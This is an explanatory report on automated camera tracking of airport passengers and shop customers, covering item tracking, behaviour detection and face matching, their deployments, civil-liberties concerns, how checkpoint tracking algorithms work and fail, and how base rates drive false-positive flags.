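# Privacy and civil liberties in the automated tracking of airport passengers and shop customers

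## What are these tracking systems, and where are they used?

Automated tracking systems use cameras and software to follow each person through an airport checkpoint or a shop, record which items that person puts down or picks up, and alert staff to anything that looks like theft or an attempt to evade screening. The cameras are often ordinary closed-circuit television (CCTV). The new part is the software, which tracks everyone in the picture at once, all day, while a guard at a bank of screens can follow only a few people. Airports have so far used these systems mainly to keep bags with their owners and queues moving, while shops buy them mainly to prevent theft. Both uses raise questions of privacy and civil liberties because nearly everyone recorded has done nothing wrong.

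### One passenger, one customer

At a security checkpoint in an American airport, an officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens travellers, may ask a passenger for photo ID. The passenger puts the card into a machine, which photographs the passenger's face and compares it with the photo on the card. An officer then confirms the match, as TSA (2022) explained when the machines arrived in Los Angeles.

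At the security checkpoint, a passenger puts a laptop, a coat and a bag on the belt, and an overhead camera could record who put down what. ALERT, a research centre at Northeastern University in Boston, has written software for this in its CLASP project, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The software uses CCTV video to log when each passenger enters and leaves the checkpoint, link items to people, and detect events such as a theft or a forgotten bag.

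The risk arises when the passenger is waiting for the body scanner and the bag has already gone through the X-ray machine. In a design from Toshiba, a second camera above the exit of the X-ray belt follows the items out and checks whoever picks one up against the links between passengers and items recorded at the entrance. Staff get an alert if a traveller starts to leave without all their items or picks up something linked to somebody else. Recording can also continue beyond the checkpoint. *How AI is used in the Atlanta airport's vast surveillance camera network* (Yamanouchi, 2026) describes the use of AI on thousands of cameras in that airport's terminals and at its kerbside.

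A supermarket customer may pass a similar series of cameras. At the door, one scans the customer's face, and software checks it against the faces of people whom shops suspect of earlier offences. In the aisles, other software analyses gestures. Farrant's *French supermarkets are turning to AI to catch shoplifters* describes systems that send employees a short video clip when, for example, someone puts a product into a bag. At the self-checkout, an overhead camera can detect an item that the customer has not scanned. Some Tesco and Lidl tills in Britain then replay the missed scan before the customer can pay, according to Retail Gazette's *Anti-theft tech*. Checkout-free shops instead use cameras and sensors to track what each customer takes, and charge for it at the exit. After the customer leaves, staff can go back to the footage and search for the face shown in a still image.

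Few places, if any, do all of this to the same person.

### Three functions that the debate mixes up

Tracking systems can have three functions, and a system can have any of them without the others. Press reports and campaigns often treat them as one thing, called "AI cameras" or "facial recognition".

Item tracking means following people and objects with cameras or other sensors and recording which person handles which object. Each recorded link between a person and an item, such as a passenger and a tray, is called an association. A self-checkout camera does this for one till and one basket. Item tracking doesn't need names, because it only has to tell people apart while they are in view. A temporary identifier is enough, meaning a label that is assigned to a person for one visit and that the operator intends to delete afterwards. Lauretta AI, a company in Massachusetts, proposed such a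 label for airports. It expires as soon as the passenger leaves the checkpoint, according to CBRNE Central, a news site on chemical, biological and similar threats. The label keeps the passenger's name out of the record, but its protection is limited because staff can still identify and approach the passenger in person while it lasts.

In behaviour detection, software or a trained officer judges from a person's gestures and movements whether they may be stealing or dangerous. This, too, can be done without knowing who the person is. Nelson Lopes, who manages a supermarket in Montreuil, near Paris, told Farrant that the software may flag a simple or ambiguous gesture, and that it works best at detecting concealment.

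Face matching compares a face on camera with stored faces, either to confirm who someone is or to find them on a list. The airport ID machine compares a traveller's face only with the photo on their own card. A shop compares each face with those on a watchlist, a stored list of people whose arrival triggers an alert. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, says in KQED's *Grocery Outlet Scans Your Face While You Shop* that SAFR Guard, the software in some San Francisco Bay Area shops, pools suspects from all the retailers that use it, so a person listed by one shop can be flagged in another. But Auror, a New Zealand company that sells crime-reporting software to shops, lets each retailer control its own list, according to Tarre (2026) in *Auror launches facial recognition tool in UK stores*.

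Systems also differ in when they match faces. Live matching checks everyone who comes in, while retrospective matching starts from an incident. In January 2026 Biometric Update's *Top UK grocers take different approaches to curb shoplifting, violence* compared the two. Sainsbury's was using the live system of the British company Facewatch, while Tesco was about to try Auror's platform, in which trained staff review footage of thefts and serious incidents and can then run face matching on still images. Sainsbury's would compare the face of a customer who did nothing to attract attention with a list, but Tesco probably would not.

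All three functions end in a flag, here meaning any alert that a system sends to staff about a person or an event. A flag may be a video clip, a message that someone on the watchlist has walked in, or a replay on the till.

Face matching always uses biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person. People disagree about whether the other functions do, and companies have good reason to say they don't, because biometric data is usually subject to stricter rules. Thibault David, chief executive of Veesion, which supplies the French shops, insists that its software performs no biometric analysis. Legal definitions differ by country, so the same product may count as biometric in one and not in another.

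Some installations have one function and some have two:

| System | Functions | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Veesion, French shops | Behaviour detection | Routine use |
| Facewatch, British shops | Face matching, live | Routine use in some chains, trials in others |
| Tesco and Lidl self-checkout cameras | Item tracking, at the till only | Use in some shops |
| CLASP, from ALERT | Item tracking and detection of thefts | Research |
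| Lauretta AI, airport checkpoints | Item tracking and behaviour detection | Development and tests |
| Checkpoint design from Toshiba | Item tracking and face matching | Design |

Nothing technical prevents a system from doing all three. Hepner worries that the retailer could start to monitor workers in its San Francisco shops, or to collect information on every customer, "without changing the camera, with only tweaks to the back-end software". So nobody can tell by looking at a camera which functions its software is running.

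### The reasons that operators give

Shops' main reason for using these systems is theft. The Office for National Statistics counted 529,994 shoplifting offences in the year to June 2025, 13% more than the year before, and the chairman of the frozen-food chain Iceland has put its losses at £20 million a year. Staff safety is a close second. Asda recorded more than 1,400 assaults on its workers in 2024, and its chair, Allan Leighton, cited staff safety in defending the chain's face-matching trial. Retailers also complain that the police do not come. The Co-op said that in 2023 officers failed to attend 79% of the incidents in which its staff had detained someone. These figures, collected by Retail Gazette, come largely from the retailers themselves. They show that shops have a problem, but not whether cameras solve it.

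Latifa Gharbi, a pharmacist in Paris, told Farrant that she pays €200 a month for the software, which saves her the cost of a security guard.

Airports give a different list of purposes. ALERT's leaflet on CLASP mentions reducing theft, forgotten items and long waits, which travellers might welcome. It also says that tracking will allow "advanced risk-based screening". Returning a forgotten laptop requires a system to link it to its owner until the owner leaves, whereas risk-based screening requires some judgement about the passenger.

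Airports also want these systems to reduce officers' work. DHS (2021) justified its award to Lauretta AI by the need to reduce contact between officers and travellers during the COVID-19 pandemic, although CBRNE Central notes that the effort began earlier. The plan was a checkpoint where passengers screen themselves while software checks that they follow the steps properly and flags abnormal behaviour. 95.5 WSB's *TSA testing new technology at Hartsfield-Jackson Atlanta International Airport* (2026) reports that a trial at five airports aims partly to shorten waits. Atlanta's airport says it put AI on its cameras to respond faster to security problems and other emergencies.

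### How far each kind has spread by late 2026

Item tracking at checkpoints is still at the research and pilot stage. ALERT built a mock checkpoint and hired actors to walk through it and act out thefts and forgotten bags, because real footage contains few such events and its use is restricted. ALERT lists TSA and five US airports among its partners, but in a leaflet last updated in June 2024 it describes what video analytics "may soon" be able to do.

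The public grants have been small. Lauretta AI received $199,950 in 2021. Baker (2023) reports in *US Homeland Security invests in object detection and tracking algorithms* that two years later DHS gave another company, Analytical AI, $199,500 for algorithms that link objects such as unattended baggage to the people who handle them. That project is aimed more at crowded public places with little protection than at checkpoint lanes. In a company announcement in December 2023, Lauretta AI (2023) said it was testing its person-tracking technology with TSA.

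A recent official paper also suggests that American checkpoints do not routinely use systems that link bags to passengers. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), which the United States presented to a regional meeting of ICAO, the UN's aviation body, covers staffing forecasts, gates that guide passengers through queues, trials of self-service screening, software that finds prohibited items in carry-on bags, and video analytics for suspicious behaviour, but not linking bags to passengers. This is weak evidence, since the paper deals mostly with artificial images for training scanners, but it would have been odd to omit a system in routine use.

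Face matching at the airport is much further along. Biometric Update reported in January 2025 that DHS describes the ID checks for travellers as fully operational. In spring 2026, TSA also began a trial of e-gates at Charlotte, the first of their kind for the agency, according to *TSA trials new security 'e-gates' at major East Coast airport* (Cudahy, 2026).

The largest known use of behaviour detection is in French shops, where Veesion alone had equipped "2,000 to 3,000 stores", including pharmacies and supermarkets, by early 2026. This commercial use has spread even though the French data protection authority considers it unlawful without a specific law.

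Cameras at the till are becoming more common too. *Everseen Adds UK Retailer to Improve Customer Experience at Self-Checkout* (Ohlemeier, 2026), which relays the supplier's own release, reports that Morrisons has signed a long-term agreement with Everseen for up to 200 of its British shops. Checkout-free shops, which track items more fully, have spread far less. Miya Knights, who publishes *Retail Technology Magazine*, told Retail Gazette that this tracking is "just too expensive".

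The fastest visible growth is in face matching in British shops. Facewatch sent more than 500,000 alerts in 2025, an average of 1,415 a day, up from 693 a day in 2024. One listed person who visits ten times can produce ten alerts, and the total also rises whenever another shop joins, so the number of shops is a better measure of growth. Sainsbury's had the system live in 55 supermarkets at the start of July 2026 and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). Facewatch also plans to send some alerts to the police, about four seconds after a listed person enters a shop, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026).

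Tesco's trial in January covered 40 shops. On 30 November 2026 the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) said in *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* that the chain would adopt both Auror's platform and retrospective face matching across its British shops. Jucan (2026), in *Unul dintre cele mai mari lanțuri de supermarketuri din lume*, a Romanian news report of the same day, describes the plan as an extension of crime-reporting software to all 3,000. The two accounts are compatible, because Auror's platform can be used with or without face matching, so a chain that adopts it is not necessarily matching faces. Asda decided in August to put the platform into all its shops after using it for ten weeks in 30 London stores, and Retail Gazette's *Asda rolls out loss prevention tool across full estate following £100k savings* (2026) presents it as a tool for reporting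 crime. Asda tested live face matching in a separate trial, in five shops around Manchester.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the United States. In July 2026, KQED found face matching at several Grocery Outlet shops in the Bay Area, and it named Target, Walmart and Wegmans among the companies that have adopted automated anti-theft software.

### Why this worries civil-liberties groups

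Police normally need some ground for suspicion before they check a particular person, but these systems check everyone. The software has to measure every face that comes through the door to find the few people on a watchlist, and it has to analyse the movements of everyone in the aisle to find one concealed bottle. Mario Trujillo, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the Grocery Outlet system "a dragnet that scans everyone". The supplier replies that it never stores the data of shoppers who match nobody on the list, and that this data never leaves the camera. If so, that removes much of the danger of later misuse, but the system still checks every shopper.

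Tracking is hardest to refuse at the airport, because everyone who wants to board has to cross the checkpoint, where a camera over the belt films them. In the opinion column *Americans are tearing down surveillance cameras. Why not at the airport?*, Elliott (2026) points out that a public revolt made the surveillance company Flock Safety rewrite its privacy rules while face scanning at airports kept expanding. Shoppers can in principle go elsewhere, but Hepner doubts that this helps customers of a discount grocer much, since they may have no other shop they can afford.

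Shoppers may not know that these systems are in use. Grocery Outlet's notice is a postcard-sized sticker on the door, with a code that links to information on opting out. Farrant reports that French shops are not required to tell customers when they use behaviour detection. Loan, a 65-year-old shopper whom Farrant quotes, compares the software to any other camera. It doesn't bother Loan as long as its use is limited and the owner does not share the footage, though customers in the shop cannot check either condition.

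## How does a system work out who is holding which item?

To a computer, a frame of video is a grid of coloured dots. To record that a passenger owns a rucksack, software has to find both in the picture, follow each across frames and cameras, and then decide that the two belong together. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake can lead to a false record about a person. Engineers have described this process most fully for airport checkpoints, and much of that work comes from CLASP (Correlating Luggage and Specific Passengers), the ALERT project introduced in section one.

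### A checkpoint staffed by actors

DHS funds CLASP through a research programme called Screening at Speed, which aims to strengthen security and make waits much shorter. According to ALERT, the engineers come from Boston University, Northeastern, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the University of Florida. ALERT does not name its five partner airports, but Northeastern University's *The next update to TSA checkpoints could start at Northeastern* names one airport operator, the Massachusetts Port Authority, which runs Boston's Logan airport. It also names Rapiscan, which makes screening equipment.

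The project addresses the everyday problem of passengers leaving their things behind, which officers then have to document and store. Michael Silevitch, ALERT's founding director, says in Northeastern University's *Will airport security checkpoints become more efficient?* that the software should detect a forgotten bag "quickly enough that you can stop the person from leaving". Henry Medeiros, one of the project's engineers, hoped to make the tracking robust enough for pilot tests in working airports, according to his slides, *Machine Learning for Video Tracking of Passengers and Divested Objects*.

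CLASP does not seem to have been used on real passengers. Medeiros's slides put it at level 4 to 5 on the nine-level scale engineers use to grade how close a technology is to everyday use, which is between a laboratory test and a test in realistic surroundings. In late 2023 the team was still developing the system at its mock checkpoint in Burlington, Massachusetts. ALERT's *Advancing Technology to Combat Explosives-Related Threats*, a page on its current projects, mentions no use of CLASP at a working airport.

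None of this rules out an unpublicised trial at one of the five partner airports, but ALERT's researchers readily publicised an earlier project that reached a real airport. VAST (Video Anomaly Sensing and Tracking) includes a detector for people who enter through an airport exit, and Northeastern University's *A VAST solution for airport security* reports that Cleveland's airport had been testing it since January 2013. ALERT says that TSA now uses the technology. Spotting one person who walks against the flow is much easier than telling dozens of people and their bags apart.

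*Tracking Passengers and Baggage Items using Multiple Overhead Cameras at Security Checkpoints* (Siddique and Medeiros, 2022) gives the fullest account of how that harder task works. It uses eight video sequences, about 35 minutes in all, from a mock checkpoint with 14 ordinary security cameras about three metres above the floor. In them, actors put bags on the belt, walk through a metal detector and collect their things on the other side. The sequences contain 146 passengers and 126 bags, but these are totals across all eight, so an actor who appears in several may be counted several times. Five sequences have 8 to 12 passengers each, and the other three are more crowded, with 20 to 38.

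### Finding people and bags from above

Most detection software is trained on photographs taken at about eye level. A ceiling camera shows a person as a head and shoulders and a suitcase as a rectangle. The standard detector that Siddique and Medeiros started with found 74% of the people in their test frames and only 37% of the bags.

The remedy relies on the fact that the same detector often recognises an object after the picture is rotated. The software makes 20 copies of each frame, each at a different angle, and runs the detector on all of them. It then rotates the results back and groups the ones that overlap. A detection that appears at many angles is probably a real object, while one that appears at only one angle is probably a mistake. The software discards the weakest groups and trains the detector on the rest, giving more weight to groups with more detections. Nobody has to label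 footage by hand, whereas every airport, and perhaps every camera, might otherwise need its own labelled footage.

After this training the detector found 96% of the people and 79% of the bags. When it missed a bag, this was often because a passenger's body or arm hid part of it. It also mistook some coats and loose items in trays for bags. A version trained on human labels found 91% of the bags, so part of the gap came from training without labels. Siddique and Medeiros took their training and test frames from the same videos, so the figures give little indication of how well the detector would work at a new checkpoint.

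### Turning detections into tracks

A detector processes each video frame separately. A second program, the tracker, matches the people in each frame to those in the last, mainly by position, because nobody moves far in a thirtieth of a second. It gives each person and each bag a number, which is meant to stay with that person or bag from frame to frame.

When one passenger bends down behind another, the hidden passenger's track breaks off, and the tracker may start a new track with a new number when they reappear. Siddique and Medeiros's software therefore looks for tracks that ended nearby up to three seconds earlier. It gives each possible pairing of an old track with a new one a penalty based on the distance between the old track's end and the new track's start. Pairings too far apart in time or space get an infinite penalty, which rules them out.

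Joining the best-matching pair of tracks first can give a worse result overall. Suppose each possible pairing has a mismatch score, where lower is better. Old track A scores 4 with new track 1 and 5 with new track 2, while old track B scores 5 with track 1 and 20 with track 2. Joining A to 1 first leaves B with 2, for a total of 24. Joining A to 2 and B to 1 gives a total of only 10. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds the set of pairings with the lowest total without trying every combination. Choosing the lowest total still relies on the assumption that people moved as little as possible while they were out of sight.

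### Passing a person from camera to camera

No single camera covers the whole checkpoint. In the mock-up, a passenger puts a bag down under camera 9, passes cameras 2 and 5, and collects the bag under camera 11. Neighbouring views overlap, so two cameras briefly film the same person. For each such pair, the software has a homography, a geometrical rule that converts a point in one picture into the matching point in the other. It uses this rule to map a passenger's path from one camera onto the next camera's picture, then looks for a path there that runs close to the mapped one.

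Siddique and Medeiros use the Fréchet distance to measure how close two whole paths are. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, both from start to finish without turning back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that could connect them throughout. Because the order of the points matters, two passengers who cross the same stretch of floor in opposite directions are measured as far apart, although their paths have the same shape. The Hungarian algorithm then chooses the pairings with the lowest total distance.

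A passenger may go in and out of view several times, so the software repeats the procedure until it finds no more links, then gives every track in the chain the first track's number. This lets a passenger keep one number through the whole checkpoint, but one wrong link can attach a stranger's number to everything the passenger does afterwards.

The handover between cameras works from positions alone, which is why developers can describe such systems as anonymous.

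### Deciding whose bag it is

The last step, the association itself, is surprisingly simple. In an earlier version of the system, Siddique and Medeiros (2020), in *Tracking Passengers and Baggage Items using Multi-camera Systems at Security Checkpoints*, gave each new bag to the nearest passenger:

$$\text{owner}(b)=\arg\min_{p}\,\lVert z_p-z_b\rVert \quad\text{provided that}\quad \lVert z_p-z_b\rVert\le 200\ \text{pixels}$$

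The software draws a box around every object it detects, then assigns each bag to the passenger whose box has its centre closest to the centre of the bag's box. If nobody is within 200 pixels, it records no owner. It does this when a bag first appears and stores the result, so that it can check at the far end of the belt whether the same person picks the bag up.

This rule got 68 of 74 associations right, or 92%. Good detection accounts for much of that, since the same rule got only 37 right with the original detector. Siddique and Medeiros used two of their five videos to adjust the settings, and on the other three the rule got 36 of 40 right. In the worst video, it found the right owner for 9 of 12 bags.

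The rule can go wrong when a family loads its things together, when someone leaves a bag and comes back for it later, or when an officer moves a bag that has no recorded owner. Siddique and Medeiros left these cases for later work, though they are common at checkpoints during school holidays. Their 2022 version labels each bag with its owner's number, so P2B1 is the first bag of passenger 2. The paper shows pictures of this working but gives no score. An accusation would depend on matching bags to owners correctly, and their published result for that step is based on 74 staged pairings.

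### How often the labels slip

An identity switch, in which the label of one person or bag passes to another, matters more here than a missed detection. The 2022 results within single cameras look like this:

| Measure | People | Bags |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the detector before the extra training | 73.8% | 37.1% |
| Found by the detector after it | 95.7% | 78.6% |
| Detections that were right, after the extra training | 96.0% | 91.8% |
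| Overall tracking score | 90.8% | 75.6% |
| Tracks followed for most of their length | 326 of 391 | 169 of 255 |
| Identity switches | 76 | 48 |

The table has far more tracks than there are passengers in the videos, because in this test a person who left a camera's view and came back counted as a new person.

The overall tracking score starts at 100% and falls by the same amount for every missed object, false detection or identity switch. Switches are rare compared with misses, so they have little effect on the score. When Siddique and Medeiros added the handover between cameras, identity switches among passengers fell by more than a fifth, from 170 to 132, but the overall score rose only from 88.5% to 89.1%. A buyer can therefore learn very little from an advertised tracking accuracy of 89% about how often the system confuses two people. Siddique and Medeiros conclude that the field needs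 measures specifically for identity switches.

Those 132 switches happened among 146 passengers. The five calmer sequences had 27 switches for 53 passengers, and the three crowded ones had 105 for 93, more than one per passenger. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because they include cases in which a passenger merely received a new number, and a label that switches and then switches back counts twice. A few passengers may also account for many of the switches. But a new number can cause trouble too, because the bag is still linked to the old one.

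Better detection does not stop the software from confusing one bag with another. Before the software rejoined broken tracks, the self-trained detector produced 68 identity switches among bags. The detector trained on human labels missed far fewer bags but produced 103 switches. One likely reason is that the software can only confuse bags it has detected.

Speed is another obstacle. ALERT describes CLASP's software as working in real time, but the 2022 system linked its tracks only after the recording ended, and its detector took a third of a second per frame. Siddique and Medeiros thought a live version would be simple to build and left it for later. Until someone builds it, staff can use the system to find out afterwards where a laptop went, but not to stop its owner at the exit.

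### From positions to "wrong bag taken"

A list of positions and owners is not yet an alarm. Wu and Radke (2011), in *Real-time airport security checkpoint surveillance using a camera network*, had already built a system that made the conversion, using volunteers at a full-scale model of a checkpoint. They used a state machine, a set of rules under which a thing is always in exactly one of a few states and changes state only when a specified event occurs. They divided the camera picture into areas that mean something at a checkpoint, such as the belt, and followed each bag through them. A simplified set of rules of this kind could run as follows:

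| State of the bag | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carried by passenger A | A puts it on the belt | On the belt, owner A |
| On the belt, owner A | It enters the X-ray machine | Out of sight, owner A |
| Out of sight, owner A | It comes out at the far end | Waiting for A |
| Waiting for A | A picks it up | Returned, no flag |
| Waiting for A | Somebody else picks it up | Flag: wrong bag taken |
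| Waiting for A | A leaves the checkpoint | Flag: item left behind |

The rules are unambiguous and easy to check, but they do not distinguish theft from innocent handling, so a husband who picks up his wife's handbag triggers the same flag as a thief.

*Full Scale Airport Security Checkpoint Surveillance using a Camera Network*, a set of slides by Karanam, Wu and Radke, gives results for four test runs lasting 25 minutes in total. The system found all 47 passengers and 67 of the 71 bags. It caught both wrong pick-ups and raised one false alarm, but two wrong pick-ups are far too few to show how often it would miss one. The slides list crowds, changing light, camera positions and groups of people as critical issues, and give work with a real airport as a next step.

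Siddique and Medeiros object that a system built on fixed areas works well within each one but cannot follow passengers and their belongings through the whole checkpoint. Their work fixes that weakness and leaves the state machine's logic intact, since a system that follows everyone everywhere still needs rules for what counts as suspicious. Between the two, *Correlating Belongings with Passengers in a Simulated Airport Security Checkpoint* (Islam, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tracked the trays as well and detected transfers of objects. It reports high detection rates and few false alarms, again at a simulated checkpoint.

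### How an identity switch becomes a theft

Suppose two passengers, Ana and Ben, stand next to each other at the belt. The software calls Ana P1 and Ben P2. When Ana puts down a rucksack and Ben puts down a suitcase, it correctly labels the bags P1B1 and P2B1.

Ben then bends to take off his shoes while Ana squeezes past him towards the body scanner. For two seconds they appear on camera as one shape, and both tracks break off, Ana's at 100 pixels along the belt and Ben's at 160. When they separate, they have changed places, and the detector finds one person at 110 pixels, who is Ben, and one at 155, who is Ana.

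The software now has to pair two old tracks with two new ones. The correct pairing would mean Ana moved 55 pixels and Ben 50, a total of 105. The wrong pairing would mean movements of only 10 and 5 pixels, a total of 15. The Hungarian algorithm picks the lower total, as designed, so Ana becomes P2 and Ben becomes P1. The handover between cameras keeps these swapped numbers through to the far end of the belt.

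When Ana picks up her own rucksack, the system records that P2 has taken P1B1, and the state machine flags that the wrong bag has been taken. Ben triggers a second flag when he picks up his own suitcase. A single two-second error has made two innocent passengers look like thieves.

The clip of the pick-up accurately shows a woman taking a rucksack, so it gives the officer who receives the flag little help in finding the mistake. The officer would have to watch the earlier footage from the other end of the belt to see who put the rucksack down, while two passengers wait with a queue behind them.

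The same error can hide a real theft. If Ben walks off with Ana's rucksack after the switch, the record shows P1 taking P1B1, and the system raises no alarm.

### Trays with tags

Airports already have a cheaper way to track the bags, which is half of this problem. In the automated screening lanes that TSA has used since 2016, each tray carries a radio tag, and readers along the belt log the tray as it passes. A camera photographs the outside of the bag, and the lane's software shows that photograph next to the X-ray image, so an officer who sees a suspicious shape on the screen knows which bag to open. These lanes are in routine use, unlike CLASP and the other systems described above that link passengers to their bags.

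A tag identifies a tray much more reliably than a camera track does. Its number cannot switch to the next tray when somebody leans across the belt, and it stays with the tray through the X-ray tunnel, where cameras cannot see. But the tag identifies only the tray, so the lane would also need a camera on the passengers to show who loaded and emptied it, with all the difficulties that Ana and Ben ran into. The tag would still remove one source of error, since the software would have to track only the people.

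### Shops where the shelf does part of the work

Checkout-free shops combine sensors in a similar way. In the best-known system, Amazon's Just Walk Out, a customer provides a means of payment at the entrance, for instance by tapping a card, and ceiling cameras then follow that customer under a temporary identifier. Many of the shelves contain scales. When a shelf becomes 330 grams lighter, the system can work out that a can of cola has gone from its records of what the shelf holds and what each product weighs. The system then needs the cameras only to determine who was reaching for that shelf at that moment.

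The shelf shows which item was taken and when, and the camera shows who took it. This is easier than matching bags to passengers at an airport, where the bags are unfamiliar and nobody has a list of them. It is still difficult when two customers reach for the same shelf at once, when someone puts a yoghurt back among the cheese, or when a parent pays for what a child picks up. Amazon's version for clothes relies on radio tags in the garments, much like those in the airport's trays.

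Amazon and the news site The Information disagree about how much the software relies on people. In April 2024 The Information reported that human reviewers had to check about 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sales in 2022, against an internal target of 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said that the workers mainly labelled video to improve the software, and that they checked only the small minority of shopping visits in which the software could not determine with confidence what someone had bought.

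Amazon responded with a description but gave no number, which would have settled the matter. The two accounts may also count different things, because a worker who labels a purchase for training has in one sense reviewed it, but has not decided anyone's bill. On either account, people looked at footage of customers who had done nothing unusual. Matching an item to the wrong person in such a shop usually leads to a wrong charge that the customer can dispute from home, whereas the same mistake at an airport checkpoint brings an officer to the passenger.

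### One till, a few seconds

Cameras over self-checkouts do a much smaller version of the same job. The software monitors one till, usually with one customer and a handful of items, and can also use the till's log. When an item moves from the basket side to the bagging side, the software checks the log for a matching scan at about the same time and flags a missed scan if there is none. Some systems also compare the product in the picture with the product on the receipt, which can catch a customer who weighs a steak as onions.

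Identity switches are unlikely at a self-checkout because there is rarely another person to confuse with the customer. The mistakes concern objects and movements. A customer may carry a handbag, phone or reusable bag across the scanner, or lift two yoghurts in one hand and scan the pack once, as the label instructs. The replay on Tesco and Lidl tills at least shows customers what the software flagged before they leave the shop. People tracked across several cameras usually have no chance to check this.

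### Gestures without items

Behaviour detection of the kind that Veesion sells to French shops does not link items to people. The software analyses short video clips from the shop's existing cameras and compares the movements in them with patterns learned from examples of theft, such as a hand that goes from a shelf into a coat. Some systems of this type first reduce each body to a set of points for the head, shoulders, elbows and wrists, and analyse how the points move. The software gives each clip a score, and if the score passes a threshold, an employee receives the clip and decides what to do.

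This lets the software avoid most of the work that takes up so much of CLASP. It does not have to track anyone under the same ID number for ten minutes, it needs no scales in the shelves, and it can run on cameras that a pharmacy bought years ago. That helps explain why thousands of shops have it while checkout-free shops remain rare.

A gesture detector also lacks the information that would clear an innocent customer. A system that tracks items through to the till could detect that a customer who put a bottle in their coat pocket later took it out to be scanned. A gesture detector flags only the moment at the shelf, so the employee has to decide whether to approach the customer before anyone knows whether they will pay. If the supplier or the shop sets the detection threshold low, staff receive clips of people putting away their glasses. If they set it high, they miss thieves who conceal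 items quickly.

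## How many innocent people does a system flag?

Wherever a shop sets the threshold, some innocent customers will score above it and some thieves below it. The numbers depend partly on the software and, to a surprising degree, on how rare theft is among the people it monitors.

### Why rare thefts make most flags wrong

Suppose a system judges events, such as bags, shop visits or video clips, one at a time. The detection rate, d, is the share of thefts that it flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of innocent events that it flags. The base rate, p, is the share of events that are thefts. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

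Out of N events, pN are thefts, and the system flags dpN of them. The other (1 − p)N events are innocent, and the system flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

The number of false positives for each correct flag is f(1 − p)/(dp). If one event in 1,000 is a theft (p = 0.001), a system that flags every theft (d = 1) and 1% of innocent events (f = 0.01) produces about ten false positives for each correct flag. Because the system already flags every theft, only a lower f would reduce this number.

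The false-positive rate is an innocent customer's chance of triggering a flag. Staff deciding how far to trust a flag need a different figure, precision, which is the share of flags that are correct.

### One false alarm in 25 minutes

Few researchers have published a count of false alarms for wrong pick-ups at a checkpoint. Karanam and colleagues did, recording one in 25 minutes at their mock checkpoint. Their slide lists 69 of the 71 bags as "normal" and two as "wrong", but they don't define either word or explain what set off the false alarm.

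The slide lists 64 normal bags and two wrong ones for the system, but 67 detected bags in all. The remaining one may well be an ordinary bag that the system mistook for a stolen one. If so, one innocent bag in 69 triggered a flag, which makes f about 1.4%. But the software also detected three bags that did not exist, and one of those could have caused the alarm instead.

A single false alarm gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 0.04% to 8%.

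If somebody takes one bag in 100,000 at a real checkpoint and the system catches every such case, an f of 1.4% would produce about 1,450 false positives for each correct flag. At 20,000 bags a day, staff would receive about 290 false positives a day and a correct flag about once every five days. The daily number of false positives would be about seven at the bottom of the interval, which staff could probably handle, and more than 1,500 at the top. The test therefore does not establish whether the system would be useful or unusable.

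The assumed base rate may be too low, because passengers also take each other's laptops by accident and staff would want to know about that too. But the mock-up probably contained fewer innocent swaps than a real checkpoint, where relatives often collect each other's bags.

For half the flags to be correct at the assumed base rate, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require around 300,000 innocent bags in a row without a false positive. At the mock-up's pace, filming that many would take 75 days round the clock. A pilot at a working airport could film that many bags much faster, but somebody would have to check the flags and record the results.

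### The same calculation for a shop

Theft is far more common in shops than at checkpoints, which helps the shop system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If 10 of 1,000 visits involve theft, a system that flags 70% of thefts and 2% of innocent visits will flag 7 thefts and about 20 innocent visits. About one flag in four is therefore correct.

An innocent customer's risk of being flagged is small on one visit but grows with repeated visits. If each visit carried an independent 2% risk, a person who shopped there every week would have about a 65% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. The risk probably differs between customers, though. Those who keep a phone in a coat pocket or carry their own bag would probably receive many of the flags, and other regular customers none.

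All four inputs are assumptions. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) reports measured ones for a detector from Paza AI, a company in Addis Ababa. Software that needs little computing power follows each customer and estimates the position of the wrists, shoulders and hips. If a customer has stayed for three seconds and then picks something up, stands close to an object or moves a hand towards the body, the system sends five still pictures to a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that can answer questions about images. The model classifies the behaviour as confirmed concealment, uncertain or normal, and either of the first two results produces a flag.

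Yagersew tested the vision-language model alone, on 169 clips that actors had recorded in a controlled setting. It flagged 51 of the 86 thefts and 6 of the 83 normal clips, so d was 59% and f was 7.2%. With only 83 normal clips, the true f could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. Yagersew reports a precision of 89.5%, which is correct for these clips, but about half of them showed a theft. In the example shop, where one visit in 100 involves theft, the same error rates give a precision of 8%.

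| Shop with 1,000 visits and 10 thefts | d | f | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 70% | 2% | 7 | 20 | 26% |
| Yagersew's rates, one clip for every visit | 59% | 7.2% | 6 | 72 | 8% |
| Yagersew's rates, clips for 10% of innocent visits | 59% | 0.7% | 6 | 7 | 45% |

The last row is more favorable to the system because it includes the filter that selects which customers the model checks. Yagersew estimates that 5 to 15% of customers would trigger the filter. The row assumes that 10% do and that the filter passes every thief on to the model. The result is probably too favorable, since the filter selects the innocent customers whose movements most resemble theft, and the model may do worse on them than on the actors. A customer may also trigger the filter several times in one visit, because the system waits only ten seconds before checking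 the same person again.

Yagersew blames the missed thefts on the test's use of five evenly spaced pictures, because the moment of concealment can fall between two of them. The system should do better in live use, where the filter picks the moment. That is plausible, but Yagersew has not measured it yet and calls measuring the system in real shops the most urgent next step.

### What benchmark scores leave out

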